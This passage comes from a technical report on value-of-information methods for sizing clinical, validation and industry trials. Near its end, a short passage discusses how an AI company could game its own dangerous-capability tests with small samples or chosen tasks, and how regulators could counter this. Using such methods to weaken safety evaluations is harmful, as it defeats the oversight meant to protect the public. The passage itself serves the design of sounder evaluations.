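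The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning one input exactly while the others stay uncertain. It caps the value of any study of that input. Here the EVPPI was highest for the number of symptom days saved. Only a randomised trial can measure this number reliably, because patients who get the drug in ordinary practice may differ from those who do not. Quality of life and the share of patients with influenza also had a substantial EVPPI, and cheaper studies can measure them without randomisation.

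Conti and Claxton compared four studies. With a year of healthy life valued at £50,000, the best sizes were:

- 963 patients for a single trial that measures everything, at £600 each
- 2,074 patients for a trial of the drug's clinical effects only, at £300 each
- 453 patients for an observational study of the illness without the drug, at £200 each
- 236 patients for a survey of quality of life, at £500 each

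The survey is small because so little was known about quality of life that researchers would learn a lot from the first few answers. The table shows the ENBS, in thousands of pounds, of each study at its best size and of the three specialised studies together.

| Design | £40,000 per year of healthy life | £50,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trial of everything | 530 | 2,092 | 1,618 |
| Clinical trial | 70 | 1,578 | 1,208 |
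| Observational study | 0 | 731 | 200 |
| Quality-of-life survey | 121 | 1,335 | 838 |
| *Sum of the three specialised studies* | *191* | *3,644* | *2,246* |
| All three, each sized on its own | 434 | 2,130 | 1,692 |
| All three, sized together | 524 | 2,180 | 1,757 |

The three specialised studies together are worth far less than the sum of their separate values at £50,000, but more than twice that sum at £40,000. This is because the decision is closer to break-even at £50,000, so any one of the studies could reverse it, and once one has, the others have less to add. At £40,000, no single study is likely to move the estimate far enough to reverse the decision, but several together might.

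The normal formula for two actions shows both effects in an example where two studies inform two independent inputs that add up to the net benefit. Each study alone would give the posterior mean a standard deviation of $100, and both together would give it one of $141, because variances add. If the two actions have equal expected net benefit today, each study is worth $40 per patient and the pair is worth $56, which is less than the $80 sum of their separate values. If one action is $200 ahead, each study is worth only $0.85, but the pair is worth $5.02, about three times the sum. Some inputs in the influenza model also multiply one another, which adds to the interaction. For example, a day without symptoms is worth more if it improves quality of life more.

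Planners who size each study separately can therefore leave out a useful one. At £40,000, the observational study is not worth running alone at any size, but the best combination of studies includes it, with 387 patients. Sizing all three studies together raises the ENBS by £50,000 to £90,000 compared with sizing them separately.

The table leaves out set-up costs. At £50,000, the best combination is worth only £88,000 more than the single trial, so the single trial is better if setting up two more studies costs more than that. The comparison also assumes that all the studies run at once. Conti and Claxton suggest that doing the survey first and using its result to design the trial might be better, but they did not calculate the value of doing so.

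They also let the two arms of the trial differ in size. The best split put somewhat more patients in the arm that looks worse on current evidence, but this raised the single trial's ENBS by less than £20,000 at all three valuations. The value the payer places on health matters far more. If the payer values a year of healthy life at less than £30,000, the top of the National Institute's usual range, the best size for the single trial is zero.

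### Computing EVSI when there is no formula

Neither of these models fits the normal formula, so the analysts had to simulate. The most general method, nested simulation, follows the definition of EVSI directly:

1. Draw a value for every unknown from the prior.
2. Simulate the data that a study of the chosen size would produce if those values were true.
3. Update the prior on these data, draw many values of the unknowns from the posterior, and average the net benefit of each action over them.
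4. Record the highest of these averages.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 thousands of times, average the recorded figures, and subtract the expected net benefit of the best action today.

Step 3 takes the most computation because it runs a whole simulation inside every round of another. Sometimes the posterior mean has a simple formula, which makes the inner simulation unnecessary. Tuffaha and colleagues described each dressing's success rate with a beta distribution, which an analyst can update by adding the simulated successes and failures to the pilot's. Most realistic models have no such formula. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2018), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes*, ran nested simulations for a model of chronic pain treatments, with 100,000 simulated studies and 100,000 posterior draws for each. Ten estimates, for five sample sizes under two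 designs, took about 311 days of computing time.

Regression avoids the inner simulation altogether. It is the default method in voi, a free package for the statistical language R, and Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, gives worked code for it:

1. Draw many sets of values for the unknowns from the prior, and compute the net benefit of each action for each set.
2. For each set, simulate one study and reduce its data to a summary, such as the average outcome.
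3. Fit a flexible curve that predicts the net benefit of each action from the summary.
4. For each simulated study, take the action with the highest predicted net benefit. Average these figures and subtract the expected net benefit of the best action today.

The method works because a regression curve estimates the average net benefit among cases that produced similar data, and that average is the posterior mean. In Jackson's example, the net benefit of a treatment is an uncertain effect minus an uncertain cost, and a study measures only the effect. With 10,000 simulated sets, voi estimates the EVSI at 0.074 for 10 observations, 0.081 for 100 and 0.082 for 1,000. The normal formula applies here and gives exact values of 0.072, 0.082 and 0.083, so the estimates are within about 3%. The EVPI is about 0.48, and even an unlimited study of the effect would capture only a sixth of it, because most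 of the uncertainty that matters is about the cost.

Moment matching keeps the full posterior update but needs only 30 to 50 of them. It assumes that the posterior mean, across possible studies, has the same shape of distribution as the net benefit would have if the study's inputs became known exactly, only narrower. For two actions, the steps are:

1. Draw many sets of values from the prior and compute the difference in net benefit between the two actions for each set. Use regression to estimate what the expected difference would be if the inputs under study were known.
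2. Pick 30 to 50 values of those inputs, spread evenly across the prior draws, and simulate one study for each.
3. Do a full posterior update for each simulated study and record the variance that remains in the difference.
4. Subtract the average remaining variance from the prior variance. What is left is the variance of the posterior mean.
5. Shrink the estimates from step 1 towards their average until they have this variance.
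6. Average the shrunken estimates, counting negative ones as zero, and subtract the prior mean, or zero if the prior mean is negative.

Heath and colleagues cover a range of sample sizes by giving each simulated study a different size N and fitting a curve proportional to N/(N + h) to the variance of the posterior mean. This curve has the same form as the normal formula for two actions, with h in place of n₀, the sample size at which the data carry as much weight as the prior. Their calculation for the pain model took 331 seconds and agreed closely with the nested simulations.

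The two designs in that model were postal surveys about quality of life, with and without a £5 reward for replying. In an earlier trial, the reward had raised the response rate from 68.7% to 75.7% and the cost per questionnaire from £4.64 to £9.35. Each reply therefore costs about £12.35 with the reward and £6.75 without it. The survey without the reward had the higher ENBS, and its best size was 27 questionnaires. Heath and colleagues counted the value of the information per person, for illustration, so a health service with thousands of patients should send many more. Their model also assumes that missing replies reduce the sample size without biasing the results. If people who ignore the questionnaire are in more pain than those who answer it, a higher response rate is worth more than the model estimates.

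### A cheap measurement alongside a precise one

A trial can also measure the same thing in two ways. *Efficient Research Design*, by Wilson, Mugford and colleagues, used data from a trial of asthma drugs in 359 patients. They had calculated each patient's medication cost twice. The precise method priced every item prescribed, at a research cost of £96.19 per patient. The rough method applied an average price to each class of drug, and they assumed it would cost a tenth as much.

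The rough method was badly biased. The new treatment had a net benefit of £56 per patient with precise costs but a net loss of £131 with rough costs, so relying on the rough method alone would reverse the decision. But the two estimates of the difference in drug costs had a correlation of 0.83, and an analyst who knows the correlation and the bias can use rough data to improve the precise estimate. Under a joint normal distribution, unlimited rough data would remove 0.83², or 69%, of the variance in the precise estimate, and only precise data can remove the rest.

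For a new study of drug costs alone, the best mix was 1,621 patients per arm with the precise method and another 819 with the rough one. Its ENBS was £855,000, compared with £820,000 for the best study that used only the precise method. The rough method would be useless without some correlation between the two, but the precise method would not be worth its price if that correlation were nearly perfect.

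A gain of £35,000 is small, and it depends on a correlation that Wilson and colleagues estimated from one trial and then treated as known. Their planned study measures each patient by only one method, so they could not use it to check the correlation, although they could check the bias by comparing the two methods' average results. They found a larger gain by varying how many patients supply each kind of data. A trial that collects all the data from 2,277 patients per arm has an ENBS of £27.3 million. The ENBS rises by about £534,000 if the trial enrols 2,913 patients per arm to measure health, but collects drug costs from only 1,637 of them and other costs from 1,064.

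### A fixed size or planned looks

A trial with a fixed size runs to the end whatever the early results show. In a group sequential trial, statisticians examine the data at planned points and stop the trial if the difference between the arms crosses a set boundary. *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design of Group Sequential Clinical Trials* (Flight, Julious and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs for a hypothetical trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, using two common boundaries and either two or five analyses. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes early stopping difficult, while the Pocock boundary makes it easier but requires a larger trial if the trial does not stop early.

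| Design | Expected participants | Expected cost | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 292 | £2.13m | £5.22m |
| O'Brien–Fleming, two analyses | 281 | £2.07m | £5.46m |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five analyses | 273 | £2.04m | £5.20m |
| Pocock, two analyses | 286 | £2.10m | £5.04m |
| Pocock, five analyses | 302 | £2.18m | £4.76m |

Flight and colleagues conclude that the O'Brien–Fleming design with two analyses is the most efficient, though they warn that the confidence intervals overlap. The evidence for that ranking is weak. The design leads the fixed trial by £240,000, but only £60,000 of that comes from a lower expected cost, because just 9% of the simulated trials stopped early. The rest comes from a higher EVSI, which is hard to believe because a trial that has at most 294 participants and sometimes stops at 148 can hardly provide more information than one that always has 292.

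Simulation error could account for the whole lead. Flight and colleagues used the regression method with 5,000 simulated trials, and the standard error of the fixed design's EVSI, scaled to the 276,000 patients affected, is about £1.4 million. They also corrected the sequential trials' results, because trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect. Without that correction, the fixed trial has the highest ENBS in all three scenarios they tested.

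Planned interim analyses were more useful when the therapy was expensive. Once it cost more than about £8,000 per patient, it was unlikely to be worth adopting and a trial had little value. The designs with five analyses then did best because they cost less. All these stopping boundaries are based on the therapy's effect on finding words, so a trial can continue after further data are no longer worth their cost. The adaptive design by Dymock and colleagues is meant to prevent this.

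## Testing a medical risk model before using it: competing rules for sample size

Doctors use risk models to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease or suffer some event, and they treat the patient if that risk is above a threshold. A model can work well in the hospitals where researchers developed it and badly elsewhere, so researchers run an external validation study before doctors use it in a new population. This study compares the model's predictions with what happens to a new sample of patients. It should show whether using the model is better than treating everyone or treating no one.

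### Net benefit at a threshold

A doctor's threshold implies how the doctor weighs the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy for any man whose risk of aggressive prostate cancer is above 10%. At exactly 10% the doctor has no preference either way. Of ten men at that risk, one has the cancer and nine do not, so finding one cancer must be worth as much as avoiding nine needless biopsies. In general, with a threshold of z, a false positive does z/(1 − z) times as much harm as a true positive does good. The net benefit per patient is then

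NB = share of true positives − z/(1 − z) × share of false positives

Net benefit is measured here in true positives instead of dollars. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical test for a group of men of whom 10% have aggressive cancer. The test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 cancers and sends 90 men to a needless biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, finding one cancer justifies nine needless biopsies, so the test's net benefit is 40 − 90/9, or 30 true positives. Biopsies for everyone would find all 100 cancers but include 900 needless biopsies, for a net benefit of zero, the same as no biopsies. At a threshold of 5%, finding one cancer justifies 19 needless biopsies. The test's net benefit is then about 35, but that of biopsies for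 everyone is about 53, so a doctor this worried about missing a cancer should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, use a hypothetical validation study of 600 men to show what happens if doctors adopt a model only when its lead in net benefit is statistically significant. At a threshold of 10%, the model's lead over biopsies for everyone was equivalent to sparing nine in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing any more cancers, but the p-value was 0.058, so doctors following this rule would not adopt the model. At a threshold of 5%, even a study of 250,000 men would have low power to detect a difference. They recommend using value-of-information analysis to decide whether more research is worthwhile.

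### The rules applied to one study

*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) sets out several rules for sizing a validation study. Its example is ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts whether a patient in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, meaning die or need critical care or help with breathing. The model's developers used the records of about 70,000 patients in eight British health regions and kept a ninth, London, for testing. Sadatsafavi and colleagues treat the London test as if it had not happened yet and base their prior for London on the model's performance in the other eight regions. The treatment threshold is 20%, so one true positive is worth four false positives.

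With a precision rule, the planner sets a target width for the 95% uncertainty interval around each measure of the model's accuracy. The case study uses three measures:

- The c-statistic is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. The target width is 0.1.
- The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of patients who deteriorate divided by the number the model predicts. The target width is 0.22.
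- The calibration slope is 1 if the predictions are spread correctly, and less than 1 if the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. The target width is 0.3.

The standard method treats the model's performance as known when it computes these widths. The Bayesian version averages the width over the prior. An assurance rule is stricter because it requires a 90% probability that the interval will be no wider than the target.

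The remaining rules concern the decision itself. Optimality assurance is the probability that the strategy with the highest net benefit in the sample also has the highest true net benefit. Relative EVSI is the study's EVSI divided by the EVPI. The last rule is to maximise the ENBS, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues write as

ENBS = M × EVSI − W × N

where M is the number of patients for whom doctors will use the model, N is the sample size, and W is the cost of recruiting one more participant, expressed in true positives.

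| Rule | c-statistic | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration slope | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target width, performance treated as known | 359 | 425 | 1,056 | 149 |
| Target width on average over the prior | 351 | 430 | 1,064 | – |
| 90% assurance of the target width | 399 | 522 | 1,181 | – |
| 90% probability of picking the best strategy | – | – | – | 306 |
| 90% of the EVPI recovered | – | – | – | 717 |

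The figure of 717 comes from resplab's *Getting Started with bayespmtools*, a guide to the paper's software that uses almost the same prior but only 1,000 simulations. The other figures are also a little noisy. When resplab's *Bayespmtools Package Tutorial* repeats the case study with slightly rounded inputs, the 1,064 becomes 1,022 and the 1,181 becomes 1,172.

### Why the sizes differ

The calibration slope requires by far the most patients, although the planners already know it well. Their prior gives a 95% probability that the slope in London is between 0.949 and 1.042, an interval less than a third as wide as the one the study is meant to achieve. The precision rule still requires a thousand patients because Sadatsafavi and colleagues assume that investigators will follow current practice and set aside the earlier evidence once they have London data. They question this practice, but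 it makes more sense for someone who doubts that London resembles the other eight regions, because the prior assumes that it does.

The planners do not know whether the model's predictions for London will be too high or too low overall. The prior allows the true rate of deterioration to be as much as 25 percentage points below the average prediction or 24 points above it. If the model underestimates risk badly enough, doctors who rely on it will leave untreated many patients whose true risk is well above 20%, and treating everyone would be better. This report's approximate, illustrative calculation from the published prior puts the break-even point at an underestimate of about 13 percentage points. The probability of a larger underestimate is about 14%, so before anyone collects data in London, using the model has about an 86% chance of being the best strategy.

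This explains most of the gap between 306 and 717 patients. A 90% probability of picking the best strategy is only slightly higher than the 86% the planners start with. Recovering 90% of the EVPI is much more demanding, because it means removing nine-tenths of the loss they now expect from choosing wrongly. Optimality assurance also counts every mistake equally. If two strategies are almost equally good, the planners may pick the wrong one even after a large study, but that mistake does little harm and so has little weight in EVSI.

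A very small study could even have a negative EVSI here. The strategy that looks best in ten patients will often be the wrong one, and investigators who ignore the earlier evidence would adopt it over one that was probably right.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend 522 patients, the largest sample required by any rule in their case study except those for the calibration slope. They chose it because going from 522 to 1,181 patients would raise the expected gain in net benefit by only 8.8%. That is a sensible use of EVSI, but 522 still comes from a precision rule. Whether that gain justifies another 659 patients depends on how many people the model will serve and what each additional record costs. If the data come from existing hospital records, the larger study might easily be worth it. The ENBS would settle the question, but they did not compute it, because the population size and the exchange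 rate between recruitment and clinical benefit both depend on local circumstances.

### When nobody can price the outcomes

A relative EVSI of 0.4 means that the study is expected to remove 40% of the loss that uncertainty now causes. To compute it, a planner needs a prior and a treatment threshold, but doesn't need to put a monetary value on a true positive, set a study budget or forecast how many patients the model will serve.

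Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) explain in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* why those missing figures are hard to get. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so it can't be compared directly with a budget in dollars. Converting it requires a full model of what happens to patients after treatment, including long-term outcomes and costs, which can take a long time and require more data. Researchers testing a new risk model seldom have such an analysis.

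Sadatsafavi and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. In a pilot sample of 500 American patients, 43 died. At a threshold of 2%, the model classed two of those 43 as low risk, along with 147 of the survivors. One true positive is worth 49 false positives at this threshold, so sparing 147 survivors a needless treatment is worth three true positives, against two missed deaths. Using the model is therefore better than treating everyone by one true positive in 500 patients. Their flat prior in effect adds one more missed death, which makes the two options almost equal.

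More data are valuable because the lead is so small. The EVPI is 1,004 true positives a year when scaled to the about 800,000 heart attacks that occur annually in the United States. A validation study of 1,000 patients has an EVSI of 806 true positives a year, so its relative EVSI is 0.80.

The normal formula for two actions gives 808 for the same study, close enough to show roughly what sample size the ENBS rule would give. The table is an illustration that counts only one year's patients and assumes three different prices for a true positive.

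| Value of one true positive | Best sample size | Relative EVSI at that size |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of recruiting 1 patient | 200 | 0.51 |
| The cost of recruiting 10 patients | 1,270 | 0.84 |
| The cost of recruiting 100 patients | 4,790 | 0.95 |

The right share of the EVPI to aim for depends on how much a true positive is worth relative to the cost of recruiting a patient. In this example, a target of 90% would require about 2,300 patients, which is the best sample size only if a true positive is worth about 26 times that cost. A planner who picks 90% therefore implicitly assumes this ratio.

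The relative measure suits a user who can agree with colleagues on a treatment threshold but not on a price, or who does not yet know how widely doctors will use the model. It also helps compare existing samples. But the user should report the EVPI beside it, because even a study that removes 90% of the expected loss gains little if that loss is negligible. In the heart attack example, the EVPI was zero at thresholds of 5% and 10%, so the ratio is undefined there and no validation study would improve the decision.

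Even a rough dollar value for a true positive usually makes the ENBS more informative. If the study of 1,000 patients cost $1 million, it would pay for itself within a year as long as a true positive was worth more than about $1,240. Someone who can't defend an exact figure may still be confident that the value is higher than that.

### Collecting more data to build the model

A validation study can change whether doctors use a model, but it doesn't change the model. Refitting the model with new data changes its predictions, which moves some patients across the treatment threshold. The data can then be valuable even when using the model is already clearly better than treating everyone or no one, because they improve decisions about individual patients.

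*Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) extends EVSI to this case. Each round of the method reweights the existing patients at random, fits a model to them and treats its predicted risks as the true ones. It then simulates new patients with those risks, adds them to the existing data and refits the model. The EVSI is the average gain in net benefit from the extra data over many rounds, calculated using the assumed true risks.

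They applied this to 1,000 heart attack patients with a threshold of 1%. Perfect knowledge of every patient's risk would be worth 89 true positives a year in the United States. Another 1,000 patients would be worth 39, a relative EVSI of 0.44, and another 16,000 would be worth 82, or 0.92. The standard precision rules for developing a model require 106, 610 or 2,013 patients, depending on the measure, and researchers normally take the largest. Safari and colleagues note that the EVSI curve is still steep at all three sizes and suggest that the standard rules may be too lenient. In the London case, the precision rules were too strict.

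A steep curve does not by itself justify a larger sample. Increasing the sample from 1,000 additional patients to 16,000 adds 43 true positives a year, or about one for every 350 extra patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost per patient and on how many years doctors will use the model.

Assurance rules also exist for model development. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two criteria. The first requires a sample large enough for the model to reach a target performance on average, and the second, one large enough to reach it with a set probability, such as 80%. The two sample sizes differ most for models that vary considerably from one training sample to another, such as deep neural networks. Neither criterion includes the cost of the data.

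An AI developer faces a similar choice when it tests a model for a dangerous capability and adds a safeguard if the score passes a threshold. The developer could instead put the safeguard on every model or on none. If it adds the safeguard whenever the probability of danger is above 5%, it treats one missed dangerous model as being as bad as 19 needless safeguards. A developer that keeps testing until the uncertainty interval is narrow may pay for runs that cannot move the result across the threshold. The analogy is weakest on outcomes, because researchers in London can see which patients deteriorate, whereas an AI developer has few models to learn from and may never find out whether a model would have caused harm without a safeguard. The developer therefore has to rely much more on judgement about how well the score predicts danger.

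## A drug company that sizes a trial for a regulator

The breech and catheter calculations were done from society's viewpoint, so a trial's value was its benefit to patients. But for a new drug, a company usually designs and pays for the trial, and a regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug. The company can't change the regulator's rule, which usually involves a significance test, and without approval it earns nothing from the drug.

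### Profit in place of benefit

Willan adapted the method to this case in *Optimal sample size determinations from an industry perspective* (2008). Profit takes the place of social benefit, and the value of the trial's data is the rise in expected profit that comes from a better chance of approval. In outline, the company looks for the n with the highest

Expected profit = M × π × P(approval | n) − cost of the trial

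Here π is the profit per patient and M is the number of patients the company expects to treat. M depends on how common the disease is, the drug's market share and the years left to sell it, with later years discounted. In *Using Value of Information Methodology to Determine the Sample Size* (2008), Willan adds that society's costs include the loss to patients who miss the better treatment during the trial, while the company's costs are purely financial.

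In an illustration with assumed figures, a company owns the treatment from the health service's decision. The 10,000 patients and the trial costs are the same, and the company shares the health service's prior. The regulator approves the treatment only if the trial shows a significant advantage in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Who sizes the trial | What adoption requires | Best size per arm | Chance of adoption |
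|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | Positive posterior mean | 250 | 63% |
| Health service | Significant result | 565 | 22% |
| Company with $250 profit per patient | Significant result | No trial | 0% |
| Company with $500 profit per patient | Significant result | 590 | 22% |
| Company with $1,000 profit per patient | Significant result | 1,170 | 30% |

The significance test alone more than doubles the health service's best trial size, because the test would block most good treatments after a trial with 250 patients per arm. The company's best size also depends on its profit, which after approval is the same whether a treatment helps barely or enormously. At a profit of $250 per patient, the company runs no trial, although one with 565 patients per arm would be worth about $556,000 to patients after subtracting its cost.

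Willan reports that the best trial size is very robust to the assumptions when a trial is highly profitable, and less so when it is not. The same pattern appears in the illustration, where a company that assumes a profit of $500 per patient when the true figure is $1,000 loses 14% of the surplus it could have had, while one that assumes $1,000 when the true figure is $500 loses 42%.

Enlarging a trial can cost a company more in lost revenue than in recruitment. Parke (2018), a presentation on drug trials, assumes two parallel trials that each recruit about 200 people a year at $20,000 per person, a market of about 100,000 patients at $2,500 to $5,000 each, and ten years of revenue. Adding 200 people to each trial would cost $8 million and delay the drug by a year. If revenue is spread evenly over the ten years, the delay would lose the company $25 million to $50 million before discounting,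 or half that given Parke's 50% chance that the treatment works.

In Willan's basic model, the trial's result affects approval but not the price. Breeze and Brennan (2014), in *Valuing Trial Designs from a Pharmaceutical Perspective using Value-Based Pricing*, let the result affect the price too. The payer sets the price so that the new drug costs £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life year it adds, and the company sells the drug only if that price is above its minimum. For a hypothetical lupus drug, they compared trials of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 patients with one to three years of follow-up. A larger trial with shorter follow-up had the highest expected profit, and longer follow-up made only a modest difference to the forecasts.

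A drug that satisfies the regulator may also have to satisfy an insurer. Jobjörnsson, Forster and colleagues (2016), in *Late-Stage Pharmaceutical R&D and Pricing Policies under Two-Stage Regulation*, show that more uncertainty about the most an insurer will pay can raise or lower a company's best sample size.

### A two-stage trial for a fixed test

A company can often do better by looking at the data partway through a trial. Chen and Willan (2013), in *Determining optimal sample sizes for multistage adaptive randomized clinical trials*, extended Willan's model to trials with several stages. After each stage, the company continues the trial, applies for approval or abandons the drug. They report that this significantly increases expected net gain.

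*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) works through a two-stage trial of a drug that may help everyone with a disease, or only the half of patients who have a certain biomarker. The prior gives a 20% probability that the drug helps nobody, 20% that it helps only patients with the biomarker, and 60% that it helps everyone with the disease. The regulator tests for a benefit in the biomarker group and in the whole population, and limits the total chance of a false positive to 2.5%. The simpler version of the test uses a Bonferroni correction, which allots half of that 2.5% to each comparison.

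The sponsor in this example is public-spirited. It maximises the benefit to future patients minus the cost of the trial, but it still has to get past the regulator's test. Approval for everyone is worth €1 billion times the amount by which the average effect exceeds 0.1 standard deviations. The trial costs €11 million to set up and at least €55,000 per participant. Iqbal and Rainforth optimise it by simulation:

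1. Draw true effects from the prior, pick first-stage sizes at random and simulate the first-stage results.
2. Let a small neural network read those results and choose whether to stop, continue with the biomarker group only or continue with both groups, and how many more patients to recruit.
3. Simulate the second stage, apply the regulator's test and compute the benefit minus the cost. Adjust the network to favour choices that did well, and repeat over many batches of simulated trials.
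4. Fix the network, simulate 400,000 trials for each of 100 possible first stages, and pick the best one.

The chosen first stage has about 93 patients per arm with the biomarker and 55 without it. The two-stage design has an expected surplus of €57.79 million, 10% more than the €52.27 million from the best trial that fixes its size in advance. An exact method reaches €57.97 million but takes 54 minutes, while the simulation takes under four. The simulation also works for tests too complicated for the exact method. With one such test, which rejects more readily, the two-stage design's expected surplus is 8% higher than that of the best fixed-size trial. Designing the trial for one of these two tests and then using the other loses only about €0.2 million.

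A sponsor who expected the regulator to act on the sponsor's own posterior would run no trial, and under the real test would earn nothing. No real sponsor would make that mistake, so the gain of 10% is the more useful comparison. The sponsor would skip the trial because, on this prior, immediate approval for everyone is worth €87.5 million. The best single-stage trial is worth €75.5 million if the regulator then acts on the posterior, and €52.27 million if it applies the significance test. Requiring a trial therefore costs €12 million, and deciding by significance costs another €23 million. Both figures assume that the prior is right, and a regulator has good reason to doubt a sponsor's prior.

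More data can make a decision worse when someone else sets the rule for making it. Suppose a regulator approves a drug only if it is at least 80% likely to work, and the evidence so far puts the probability at exactly 80%. The regulator approves, with a 20% chance of being wrong. Now suppose another study would move the probability to either 90% or 70%, with equal chances. At 90% the regulator would approve, with a 10% chance of being wrong, and at 70% it would reject, with a 70% chance of being wrong. The average chance of a mistake doubles to 40%. A sponsor who wants only the right decision, and counts both mistakes equally, should not run that study. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that this can't happen if the expected loss under the rule is a concave function of the probabilities, as it always is when decision-makers act on their own beliefs and values. For any other rule, there is always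 some case in which better data increase the expected loss.

The sponsor also has to collect the evidence that the decision-maker wants. In another of their examples, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods divided into 16 zones, and a sceptical consumer suspects four of them. If the manufacturer stops inspecting once it has reached its own conclusion, it persuades the consumer to accept fewer than 1% of batches. If it plans for the consumer's decision rule instead, it makes 96% of its first five inspections in the suspect zones, and its expected loss is 36% lower than under the best alternative.

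### Whom to recruit for a small pilot

Requiring a significant result affects which participants a trial should recruit, as well as how many. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) studies pilot trials that decide whether a larger trial follows. If the pilot's result is significant, researchers run the larger trial, and if that is significant too, the whole target population gets the treatment. The pilot's designer wants to maximize the expected improvement in that population. Li and colleagues prove that the best pilot recruits from only one group if the budget is small enough, and recruits a representative sample if the budget is very large.

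The reason is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average true effect among the participants divided by its standard error. The test statistic is this ratio plus random noise of a fixed size. In a tiny pilot the noise is much larger than the ratio, so a good treatment passes only slightly more often than a useless one, which passes 2.5% of the time. The difference is roughly proportional to the ratio. Suppose the effect is 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in another, and the pilot is large enough for a standard error of 0.5. Recruiting only from the first group gives a ratio of 0.6 and an 8.7% chance of passing, while an even mix gives a ratio of 0.4 and a 5.9% chance. If recruitment costs are equal, a mixed sample's ratio is an average of the separate groups' ratios, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

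The designer doesn't know the effects in advance and cares about more than passing. Li and colleagues therefore rank each group d by

E[τ_d × T × B] / √c_d

where τ_d is the effect in that group, T is 1 if the larger trial succeeds and 0 otherwise, B is the average effect in the target population, and c_d is the cost of recruiting one person. The square root appears because a fixed budget buys fewer people from an expensive group, and the signal grows with the square root of their number. A group scores well if it is cheap, if the treatment probably works there, and if success there predicts success in the whole population. When the effect is nearly the same everywhere, only cost matters, and the best small pilot is the convenience sample that reformers complain about.

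A very large pilot has almost no sampling noise, so its result depends on whether the average effect among the participants is positive. If the participants differ from the target population, some treatments that would help that population will fail the pilot and some that would harm it will pass, however many people take part. A representative sample of that size avoids both errors.

Li and colleagues apply the model to a hypothetical pilot for the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a real American trial of lessons that teach students that ability can grow. The real trial included 6,320 lower-achieving ninth graders. Li and colleagues divide schools into six types by achievement and by how much students support one another's efforts. Earlier theory suggested that the lessons would work best in schools with medium achievement and supportive peers, so the prior mean effect is 0.10 standard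 deviations there and 0.025 to 0.05 elsewhere. If the pilot has fewer than 323 students, the best design recruits only from the most promising schools. Above 823 students, a representative sample is better than that design, and by about 2,000 it is close to the best possible.

Those thresholds depend on assumed prior means, an assumed correlation of 0.5 between school types and equal recruitment costs, so another study would have different ones. The effect comes from the significance test, not from small samples themselves. Li and colleagues point out that the best mix changes less sharply with the budget when researchers design a trial to limit the worst-case loss, without a significance test.

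A sponsor who only wants to pass would rank groups more simply, by expected effect divided by √c_d. This ranking would not account for whether the chosen group resembles the people who will later get the treatment.

### Are fixed error rates a useful check?

Decision analysts would drop the significance test and decide by expected net benefit alone. Claxton (1999) gave this position its name in *The irrelevance of inference*. According to *CMA or CEA?*, the argument is that hypothesis testing is arbitrary and irrelevant to the decision. In *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information* (1999), Claxton applied this argument to drug regulation, which he called inefficient because it demands arbitrary amounts of information and holds very different technologies to the same standard of evidence.

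The case for fixed error rates begins with the sponsor's interests. Suppose the company with a profit of $500 per patient knows that its treatment does $100 of net harm to each patient. The regulator doesn't know this but is sceptical, with a prior mean of −$100 and a standard deviation of $400. If the regulator approves whenever the posterior mean is positive, a trial with 200 people per arm has a 31% chance of leading to approval, so the company spends $300,000 for an expected revenue of $1.5 million. Under the significance test, the chance is 1.4% and the expected revenue is only about $68,000, so the company does not run the trial. A token trial with five people per arm would still be slightly profitable, because its result is almost pure chance. It would be unprofitable if the regulator required two significant trials, as Parke assumes.

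The regulator can't settle its prior before choosing a rule, because the rule affects which treatments companies submit. A decision analyst can reply that the regulator in this illustration had the wrong prior, and that it should expect harmful treatments and demand stronger evidence if companies submit them, but that prior would still depend on the rule. Claxton's argument is sound for someone who already has the data and must choose, but it leaves out how an announced rule affects which trials companies run. A fixed error rate is also practical because it holds whatever the sponsor believes and doesn't require anyone to agree on a prior.

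Neither argument supports using 5% for everything. A rate strict enough to deter useless submissions in a market worth $5 million may be far too lenient in one worth $5 billion. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* chooses the significance level and sample size together from society's viewpoint, and gives an example in haemophilia. This keeps a public rule but lets it depend on the stakes and the number of patients.

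The error rate is also only a partial check, because a company can still recruit the patients most likely to respond. A power calculation reveals little about a company's motives either. Willan observes that planners often start with the sample they can afford and work backwards to the "smallest important difference" that would justify it.

An AI company that sizes its own safety tests may have the opposite incentive to a drug company, though this is an inference from the drug cases, not a published finding. A drug company needs a significant result to sell its product, so too small a trial hurts it. But if an AI company may release a model unless a test shows significant evidence of danger, a small test helps it. Suppose that access to a model raises people's scores on a dangerous task by half a standard deviation. A study with 10 people per arm will miss this about 80% of the time at the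 5% level, and one with 64 per arm about 20% of the time. The company would also benefit from choosing people or tasks for which the model makes the least difference. A regulator can reverse the first incentive by requiring evidence that the danger is below a stated limit, so that a small, inconclusive test counts against release. To address the second, someone outside the company should choose the participants and tasks.

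## The 2025 laboratory trial of novices with language models

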